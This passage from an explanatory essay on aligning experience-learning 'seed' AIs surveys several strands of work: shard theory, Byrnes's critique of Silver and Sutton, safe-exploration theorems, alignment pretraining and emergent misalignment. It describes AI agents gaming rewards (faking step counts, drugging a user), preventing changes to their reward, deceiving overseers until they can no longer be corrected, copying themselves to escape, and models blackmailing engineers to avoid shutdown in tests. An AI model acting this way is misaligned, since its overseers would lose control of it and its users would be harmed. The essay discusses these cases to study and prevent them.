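| The general learning rule and how fast each region learns | A detector for whether someone has higher status |
| The broad layout of the brain | A procedure for keeping one's values when one's ontology changes |

A circuit might get around this obstacle if concepts formed in roughly the same place in everybody, because it could look for them there. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different organisation. A circuit that checked the usual location would miss their concept of a person, yet they also care about other people.

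He first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 8 per cent, then lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of an old dispute about instinct. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that chicks are born with a tendency to peck, but other researchers traced pecking to movements the embryo makes inside the egg.

If Turner is right, rich values can grow from crude rewards, and the designers of a seed AI might not need to build in much. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of that theory, guesses that the brain's innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, 3,000 lines come to about a million bits. That is still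 very little, though it is roughly eight times as much as Sutton's five pages of code for OaK.

The critique draws on behaviour genetics, which studies how far differences between people are inherited. But evidence that people's values are partly heritable doesn't refute Turner. Mathematical ability is also partly heritable, though the genome is unlikely to encode any algebra. Genes could affect both values and mathematical ability through general features, such as how quickly parts of the brain learn.

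A reviewer of Turner's essay raised a more serious objection. Evolution built circuits for fear, hunger and aggression long before the cortex appeared, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. The thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the old fear response because the cortex has learned to expect that response. The genome could then link a response to a thought without encoding where in the brain the thought occurs. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the mechanism works for abstract concepts.

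### Small but not yet understood

Steve Byrnes, who proposed that most of the brain learns from scratch, shares many of Turner's premises but is less hopeful. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that people care about each other because the human reward function contains particular social drives, and that nobody yet knows how these drives work.

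He asks the reader to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. An observer can learn from this that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds his being there. These facts give the observer no reason to join the queue unless the observer already likes ice cream. Most people also have an innate wish to fit in, so what others do, especially people they admire, starts to seem like what they should do. A learner without such a drive could understand Ahmed perfectly and not care whether he lived or died.

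Byrnes thinks that people with no innate social drives show it is possible to understand others without caring about them. Such people can be good at working out what others think and feel, and he cites a case in which therapy meant to teach a man empathy seems to have taught him to fake it. That case is an anecdote, but the general point doesn't depend on it, since hunters also use their understanding of animals to kill them.

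He also suspects that the human reward function depends partly on what a person is thinking, not only on what the person does or senses. If so, the genome does overcome Turner's obstacle. Turner had said this would be enormous news for AI, because engineers might copy the solution.

So a million bits might be enough in principle, but designers would need to know which bits to specify. The chick's imprinting rule shows how much the effect of a crude drive depends on its surroundings. On a farm it attaches the chick to its mother, and in Wood's laboratory it attached chicks to a rotating object on a screen. Human drives evolved over many generations of people who grew up among other people. A seed AI would develop in a very different environment, so even an exact copy of those drives might not produce the same values.

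### Silver and Sutton's plan

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes a design that needs even less value content than a human baby seems to have. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent rewarded for only one measured result, such as profit or energy use, would not reliably do what its users want. They therefore suggest having a neural network choose and combine several such measurements.

The network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number as the reward. If the user asked for help getting fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report their satisfaction, and these reports would gradually adjust the network. The agent would pursue the chosen measurements as a lower-level goal, under the upper-level goal of user satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of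 human data could direct a large amount of learning this way.

They see a safety advantage in this. An agent told to make paperclips would notice that people were becoming worried, and its reward could change before the factories used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when somebody games the system, and they admit that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect slow real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to limit the pace of self-improvement.

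*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post sympathetic to the approach, criticizes the paper for not explaining how the two levels would work. The paper leaves open which observations should become rewards, which should take priority when two conflict, and how the agent would revise what it had already learned without drifting from what the user meant. Answers to these questions would be value content, so the proposal needs more of it than it appears to.

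### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience in much the way Silver and Sutton describe. He thinks their plan for its values would produce an agent that cooperates with people while that benefits it and turns on them when it no longer does. He gives three reasons.

The first is specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its programmers didn't intend. In a well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Suppose a fitness agent's reward is one point per thousand steps on a wearable tracker plus one point per hour of sleep. A healthy day of 10,000 steps and eight hours' sleep earns 18 points. If the agent attached the tracker to a paint shaker and recorded 100,000 steps, the same night's sleep would bring the total to 108. If the user complained and the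 network stopped counting steps, the agent could still drug the user to sleep for twenty hours. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to force the user to report being satisfied.

Byrnes considers the two-level design separately, imagining a system that sets the weights on 100 measurements, guided by two buttons marked "good" and "bad". If every combination of weights leads to dangerous behaviour in a sufficiently capable agent, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses among them. He calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit". To support the claim that every combination is dangerous, he gives examples rather than a proof, and he invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function that would survive his scrutiny.

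The second reason is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. Agents of this kind judge their plans by a learned value function, which is only an estimate of future reward. Similarly, a person may refuse an addictive drug because they expect to regret it, although their brain would reward them for taking it. Some people with a drinking problem take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is wise from the person's point of view, but a programmer who relied on the original reward function would lose control of an agent that did the same. The reward can correct the value function after a plan has failed, but that is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer.

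The third reason is that the usual way of fixing such faults fails once an agent is good enough at planning to work around the programmers' intervention as it would any other obstacle. Programmers train an agent, look at what it does, change the reward or the environment if they don't like it, and try again. This works well today, and Byrnes expects it to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for quite a while. But a more capable planner might behave well until the programmers could no longer correct it. If it made a clumsy attempt at deception before that, they would probably train away the visible symptom and think they had solved the problem.

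This third argument matters most for Silver and Sutton's plan, because they answer the first two by saying that people will notice and correct errors. In their paperclip example, they assume that the agent lets its reward change. An agent that already values paperclips, and can foresee the change, has the same reason to prevent it as any other agent with a fixed goal. A very short planning horizon would remove much of that reason, but Byrnes points out that it would also remove the long-term planning Silver and Sutton want.

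### Replies

Silver said in a podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton has tended to question the worry itself. At a conference in September 2025, he said that certain organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI had stoked and exaggerated it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). When Patel suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. He also thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop in a particular way, though he wanted any change to be voluntary.

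Disagreement about values is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, which has to combine everyone's wishes. It is a weak objection to Byrnes's argument, because he deliberately considers only clear cases, such as an AI waiting for a chance to kill its users. And if change should be voluntary, somebody still has to get an AI to care whether people have agreed to it.

A commenter on the post gave a more technical reply, that specification gaming also makes systems less useful. An AI that writes convincing research papers is no help if the papers are worthless. AlphaZero could become superhuman because nobody can cheat at a simulated board game, but an AI can cheat at most real tasks. Companies may therefore have to solve much of the problem before they can build very capable agents.

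Byrnes answered that a company could give a person a reward button and tell them to press it only when they were sure of the result. An agent told to earn a billion dollars honestly could work for a year and get its reward after an audit. He said this method would be enough to train a highly profitable agent, and would work until the agent could seize the button. The commenter objected that waiting for human judgement would lose most of the value of automation, and that an agent which could seize the button but didn't would be good evidence that its makers had made real progress.

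They also disagreed about whether such agents could work on the problem of values. The commenter thought they could, because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Byrnes thought an agent rewarded for convincing people would learn to be convincing. He also thought experts have argued about this subject for so many years that some must already believe wrong arguments.

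## Can a nearly blank system explore safely?

An agent that learns from its mistakes has to survive them, and so do the people around it. If it starts with no knowledge of a danger, it can learn about it by encountering it or being told about it. Otherwise, it might guess from its experience of similar things, but only if it already has some bias about which things are similar.

### Two unmarked levers

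Suppose an agent faces two levers that look identical. One gives a point for every pull, and the other ends the run for good. The agent has no prior reason to prefer either, so it has a 50% chance of surviving its first pull. More intelligence or computing power wouldn't improve those odds, because the agent has no evidence to reason from. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They use it to show that, without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee good results in a world with irreversible mistakes.

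Now suppose the agent has found that the left lever pays half a point every time. The right lever might pay a full point, or it might end the run. If the right lever is in fact deadly, and the agent tries it at step *t* with probability 1/*t*, starting at step 2, its chance of surviving through step *n* is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*n* − 1)/*n* = 1/*n*.

After 1,000 steps, that probability is one in a thousand. If the probability of trying the lever falls faster, as 1/*t*², the agent has an even chance of never touching it. But it would have the same chance of never touching a right lever that gave double the reward. The agent cannot tell whether the lever is harmful or rewarding without pulling it, so any schedule that makes it less likely to pull a harmful lever also makes it less likely to discover a rewarding one.

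### The curiosity theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its environment never restarts and may follow any probabilities that a computer could calculate. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

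V*(history) − V(history) → 0 with probability 1.

V is the agent's expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less, and V* is the highest V that any policy could achieve from the same point. A weaker version requires only that the average gap between V and V* shrinks to zero.

This demand seems modest because it compares the agent only with what other policies could achieve from its current position. An agent at the bottom of an inescapable pit meets it easily, since no policy could do better from there.

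The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with some fixed minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to. A chess program can work normally without that ability, but a robot without it could hardly drive, climb or use tools.

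The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action *n* times and never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until try number *n* + 1, and then pays the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it would never make that extra try in the second one either. It would keep falling short of the best possible result there, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.
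4. The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If one course of action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent, and this chance keeps falling towards zero.

An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test even possibilities it considered unlikely, such as whether it could fly by jumping from high enough. One of the researchers wondered about this as a child. He thought it unlikely and never jumped, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

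Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about how agents should explore dangerous environments.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns an unlimited lifetime and sets no deadline for the disaster, so an agent might do useful work for years first. It also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. If designers tell an agent that jumps from a great height are fatal and that no reward follows them, it doesn't need to test this. But the theorem covers any event, so the destruction of a city would also have to either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about.

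The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 for ever, which the agent initially considers 50 per cent likely. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if it tries that action at step 100 and still gets 0, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so it stops trying.

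Giving up exploration can be sensible, but whether AIXI does so at the right time depends on its prior. It may never explore if its prior is dogmatic, and may explore far too much if its prior is overly optimistic. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests excessive optimism by offering agents a high-reward action that can be a trap. Agents that gave a risky world a probability of 1 per cent, when 99 per cent was correct, repeatedly chose the trapped action. Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it, reduced the losses only slightly.

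### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action it expects to earn the most reward, but sometimes lets the mentor choose. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero.

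In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a penalty of 30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. An approximate version of Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps and did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee is safe only when exploring, and it could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it had generalised badly from what it had seen.

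Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that remaining risk with an agent that plans for the worst. It ranks its models of the world by probability, keeps the most likely ones until they cover a chosen share β of its beliefs, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result among them. Suppose it knows an old lever that pays 0.5 and is considering a new one:

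| Model of the new lever | Agent's belief | Value of the new lever | Value of the old lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays very well | 80% | 1 | 0.5 |
| It pays slightly better | 17% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| It ends the run | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

With β at 95 per cent, the agent considers only the top two models. The worst case for the new lever is then 0.6, so the agent pulls it. With β at 98 per cent, the agent also considers the third model, so it stays with the old lever.

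This agent asks its mentor to act when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, or when every action has a worst case of zero. Its performance also reaches at least the mentor's level while its requests fade away. Cohen and Hutter then prove a safety result for events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time on its own initiative is at least

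1 − (1 − β)/w.

Here *w* is the prior probability that the agent assigns to a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops once the event occurs. Until the event occurs, the agent's experience fits both worlds equally well, so the agent cannot rule out the one where reward stops. If *w* is one in 100,000, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.9999999.

The designers don't have to define the catastrophe, or even think of it, but they do need a mentor who won't cause it and a set of models that includes the true world. Except in very simple cases, they also need far more computing power than anyone has, and the performance results don't include a timeline. The formula gives a worse result for a blank agent because the agent spreads its beliefs over so many possible worlds that *w* is tiny. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise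 *w* by giving the agent more of the mentor's experience.

The result also covers welcome events, such as a seed AI's first rewrite of its own code. Because that rewrite has no precedent, a sufficiently pessimistic seed would probably leave it to its mentor. The agent can still surpass the mentor by choosing better among things the mentor sometimes does. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour heads. But as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to do something its mentor would never do, which is a problem for a system meant to go far beyond its makers.

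### How often does an agent have to ask?

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out how quickly an agent can reduce its requests for help. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Its score for the step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of these probabilities. A low average risk can still produce a poor overall score, since an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

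To learn from the mentor, the agent has to carry advice over from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation: if the agent is in situation x and follows the mentor's advice for situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Similar situations therefore call for similar precautions.

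This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. They divide the possible situations into many sections, so that the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections along a line of length 1, L is 1, and the agent asks about very few of them in a million steps. It guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so after half a million of them, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

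The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks at random now and then, and also whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. For a choice between two actions, its expected results over T steps are

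extra risk compared with the mentor: O((dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T)

requests: O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ)).

The O means "up to a constant factor". The number *n* is how many dimensions it takes to describe a situation, *d* measures how complex the family of policies is, and D is the greatest distance between situations. A small σ means that situations may cluster in a narrow region, which makes the problem harder. (For some especially learnable families, the result holds even if an adversary picks every situation.)

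Both the extra risk and the share of steps with a request shrink to zero, but the speed depends heavily on *n*. Ignoring the constants, logarithms and other factors gives a rough idea:

| Dimensions | Steps before the bounds fall to requests on 10% of steps and 1% extra risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁴² |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer requests. But a camera image has many thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee has little practical use unless something reduces the image to a few relevant features.

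Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in a world that never resets. They describe their agent as starting with no prior knowledge. It knows nothing about its particular environment, but it has a mentor, a family of candidate policies and a measure of distance that reflects danger. An agent that measured distance by colour and shape would place a death cap very close to some edible mushrooms and see no reason to ask its mentor before eating one.

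An agent without a mentor could refuse to act when it is unsure. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give an agent a policy that works in familiar situations and the option of doing nothing, which always scores zero. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. They show that an agent that always acts on its first step, however strange the situation, can have infinite expected loss. They also propose a cautious algorithm whose average loss shrinks to zero, as long as situations keep coming from the same source.

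If every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help, and the best it can do is never act. A newly started blank agent is in much the same position, because nothing is familiar to it yet. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as when a car is in the fast lane or a surgeon is halfway through an operation.

### Training inside a simulation

David Silver's answer is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulation. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he says his company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to put agents into simulations where they can learn to achieve goals and work together. He is reluctant to describe the simulations in detail. When the interviewer worries that such an AI might find solutions that conflict with human interests, Silver replies that the developers will be able to watch how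 an agent treats others, including "lesser intelligences", and see what behaviour emerges.

A simulation solves the problem of the two levers if it contains them. The agent can pull the deadly lever, start again and remember the result, so no mistake in the simulation is permanent. AlphaZero learned this way by playing against itself, and the enormous number of games it lost did no harm.

The test with weaker agents is also a good one, because it can expose an agent that cooperates only because it needs others. In a simulation, developers can make the agent far more capable than those around it at an early stage and see whether it exploits them.

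What the agent learns about danger still depends on how well the simulation matches the world. It cannot discover a danger that the designers left out because they had never heard of it. Silver says that a language model released among people who believed in a flat Earth would go on treating the Earth as flat. But a simulation built by the same people would probably have a flat Earth too. An agent meant to discover new science will eventually have to leave the simulation, and it will then be exposed to the dangers that nobody knew about.

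Instead of writing the simulation themselves, designers could have a network learn it from data, as MuZero learned a model of its games, but this can hide dangers in another way. Engineers often train such networks to minimise the squared error of their predictions, which pushes the networks towards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a robot on a narrow ridge is equally likely to slip left or right, the average outcome is that it stays on the ridge. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only this average future cannot avoid an irreversible outcome.

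Good behaviour in the simulation also has to continue outside it. Suppose developers watch 10,000 independent runs and never see the agent harm a weaker one. They can then be 95 per cent confident that it causes such harm in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. At that rate, a million copies that each met one such situation a day could still cause up to 300 harmful incidents daily. The calculation also assumes that real situations resemble the simulated ones, and that the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a simulation. An agent that had learned to be kind only while somebody could switch it off would pass all 10,000 runs, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't expose it. A more capable agent would probably be better at telling the simulation from the world.

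Plaut, Zhu and Russell make a related objection to training only in a controlled laboratory. They argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after its release, and learning systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. This is a reason to combine the methods. A simulation could supply the policy for familiar situations that Liaw and Plaut assume, and the agent could ask a mentor or hold back when the real world looked different from the simulation.

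Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this sort of arrangement to raising a child. Parents try to make her surroundings safe enough to explore that she may break an arm but not her neck. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

A seed AI complicates the comparison because it may rewrite itself after it has left the simulation. The developers would have watched an earlier version, and the new one might have a different sense of which situations are familiar. They could send each new version back through the simulation before letting it act, as the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent before adding it to the archive. But this works only if the seed cannot put a rewrite into effect without them.

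## Is a nearly blank seed safer than one trained on human text?

Testing each new version of a seed protects people only if the testers can tell a safe version from a dangerous one. They would have very different things to examine in a nearly blank program than in a pretrained language model.

### What developers can check

A blank seed is much easier to check at the start than a pretrained model. A careful engineer could read the five pages of code that Sutton envisages for OaK within a day, but nobody could work out what a pretrained model will do by reading its billions of adjustable numbers. A short program is also better suited to proofs like the Gödel machine's.

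But a learning program's code determines only how it learns, and most of its later behaviour depends on its experience. DeepMind's programmers wrote AlphaZero's learning procedure and still had to watch it play to find out which openings it preferred. A programmer can prove some things about a program from its code, such as that it never writes to a certain part of its memory, because the code gives "memory" an exact meaning. But to prove that the program will never deceive anyone, she would need an equally exact definition of deception that applied to whatever concepts the program later formed.

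Once it had learned a lot, a blank seed would probably be as opaque as a language model, and perhaps more so. Nothing in its training would push it towards concepts that people have words for, just as nothing in MuZero's training did.

A pretrained model is opaque from the start, but people can test it before they let it change itself. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 report by the British government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Pretraining helps most with auditing, because testers can describe a situation to the model in words and see what it does.

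*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic changed how it trains its Claude models, and The Jerusalem Post reports that those from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail people in tests. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the motive has gone, since a model might learn to recognise this kind of story. But the testers found a serious fault using only made-up situations, a method that would not work on a newly started blank seed because it could not read.

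The newspaper also describes an Anthropic method, natural language autoencoders, that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Developers might build a similar tool for a blank learner, but they would first have to find words for concepts that no person had described.

### Carlsmith on human concepts

Text also gives a model human moral concepts, which a blank learner might form differently or never form at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, asks how much this matters. He wrote the essay in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reconstructs their central argument as follows:

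1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most like is one that humans would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create the world it most liked.
4. So if people build superintelligence with current methods, it will take over and create a worthless world.

Carlsmith has doubts about the first premise because of pretraining. A language model has to learn early on what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, so later training can build motives out of those concepts. Evolution, by contrast, selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on one's genes) but could not make them want it directly, because nobody had the concept until recently. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025),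 he adds that the characters a model can play already seem to track human notions of good and bad.

Understanding honesty doesn't make a model honest, as Carlsmith acknowledges. But a pretrained model has some grasp of human values before anyone trains it to pursue goals, which helps with Bostrom's timing problem. A blank learner might become a skilled planner before it understood those values. If it were trained among simulated agents, it would probably form some concept of a misleading signal, but that concept would fit those agents and might not fit people.

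### Honesty and "schmonesty"

Carlsmith also argues that AIs with strange motives could still be safe. He thinks developers should aim for a corrigible AI, which in his sense follows instructions and doesn't seize power, even though its motives are imperfect. This aim tolerates more error than trying to build a sovereign AI. A sovereign AI would shape the whole future without accepting human correction, so its values would have to be almost exactly right.

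He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI might still behave honestly in the new situations it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers presumably don't see cats as people do, since they make some mistakes no person would, yet they recognise most new photographs of cats. Searching for the image they rate most cat-like would be a much harder test of whether their concept matches the human one.

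The example suggests that a rule is safer as a filter than as a target. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one lie in every thousand actions. An AI that lists ten ordinary options and discards the dishonest ones will have a permitted lie on its list about 1 per cent of the time. If it searches a million plans for the most profitable, about a thousand will contain a permitted lie, and the search will tend to pick one of them when lying is profitable.

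Carlsmith recognises this danger, which AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. If a rule blocks one harmful route to a goal, a strong planner may find a similar one. A rule against lying also needs the right weight. If it weighs too little, the AI will break it when the stakes are high. With too much weight, the AI may be so preoccupied with avoiding any risk of a lie that it becomes useless. He thinks these problems would arise even for an AI with perfectly human concepts.

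A commenter on the essay objected that good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because an AI that wanted only reward would behave well while its developers controlled it and might stop once it could escape. The commenter also thought that people keep to moral rules partly because they find it rewarding to think of themselves as good, whereas an AI trained mainly to get results would learn the rules only superficially. Carlsmith's essay partly answers the first objection by arguing that people who treated the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as bad news should treat the rarity of similar incidents since then as good news. That is a fair point, but an AI waiting for its chance to escape would also avoid such incidents.

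If Carlsmith is right that safe motives can be strange, a blank seed could be safe too. But he accepts that strange concepts make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and his plan relies on instructions, which people write in human terms. A blank learner would have to learn those terms before it could follow the instructions. The commenter's worry applies at least as strongly to a blank learner, because an agent trained only on reward is the most likely to care only about reward. The reward function would then have to supply all its good motives. Byrnes objected to Silver and Sutton's plan on these grounds, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he says the question of what code would do this is unsolved.

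Carlsmith thinks that relying on AIs with strange motives might work, but that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it."

### The case for keeping human data out

According to WIRED, Mhatre, one of Ineffable Intelligence's backers, asked Silver about safety and came to believe that Silver's approach may be a better way to build aligned AI, because it depends less on learning from human behaviour.

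The magazine gives little of the reasoning, but there is a good case for the claim. Human text is full of people who lie, cheat and seize power, and of stories in which machines do the same. A model trained to predict that text has to learn how such characters think. It also learns about the people who will oversee it and may have read about their methods. A blank agent starts without this knowledge, so it would have to discover for itself that it has overseers and that it could deceive them.

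An agent can learn to cheat without ever having read about cheating, though. The boat-racing agent that never finished its race had read nothing about dishonesty. A blank agent that competes with others in a simulation could likewise learn to mislead them if that earned more reward. To help people with science or medicine, it would also have to learn about people eventually, and by then it may already have firm goals.

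### How stories about AI change a model

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this case, the idea that text about AI makes models behave worse. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile descriptions of other non-human minds, which together made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. They trained two others on the unfiltered text plus millions of machine-written documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs facing difficult choices and behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

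The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad option always had some practical appeal, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. The added documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

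| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, first group | Bad choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever was on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| The web, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The web, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI helped, which gives Mhatre's claim some support. Adding documents with good examples helped much more, even on questions those documents did not cover. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never seen the reasons against the bad option, while many of the added documents describe an AI that considers doing harm and decides against it. On this evidence, a system that has read nothing about a harmful option is less safe than one that has read about others rejecting it. But the filtered model still learned from human text on every other subject, so the experiment can't show how a fully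 blank learner would behave.

The figures of 45 and 51 per cent are close to the 50 per cent that a model would score by choosing at random. They show that these models had little preference for the good option, which is different from wanting to do harm. The test also used written questions, and a model might act differently in a real task.

All four models then received the same further training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained only on ordinary web text still made bad choices 34 per cent of the time on the first group of questions, compared with 9 per cent for the one initially trained on text about good AIs. Oddly, the model initially trained on text about bad AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to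 train away later.

Adding the good documents only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout, so developers could use this method at low cost. After the further training, the rate of bad choices was 15.2 per cent with the late addition, compared with 13.2 per cent for inclusion throughout (both without the instruction). Models trained on the documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

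### Bad code and bad characters

A text-trained model can also turn bad after pretraining, for reasons that have little to do with stories about AI. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment.

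In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than absurd ones, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss them.

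*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models trained on narrow sets of medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The effect occurs in several families of models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse plainly harmful requests, so a tester who checked only for refusals could miss the misalignment.

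One explanation is the persona selection model, which *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* describes. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects one to be the assistant. Every training example is then evidence about which character the assistant is. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the assistant is malicious and a 99 per cent probability that it is decent. If a malicious assistant would write flawed code 90 per cent of the time and a decent one 10 per cent, three flawed answers raise the probability of malice to 88 per cent.

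Wang and colleagues found evidence for something like this inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. They called the one with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. Boosting it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

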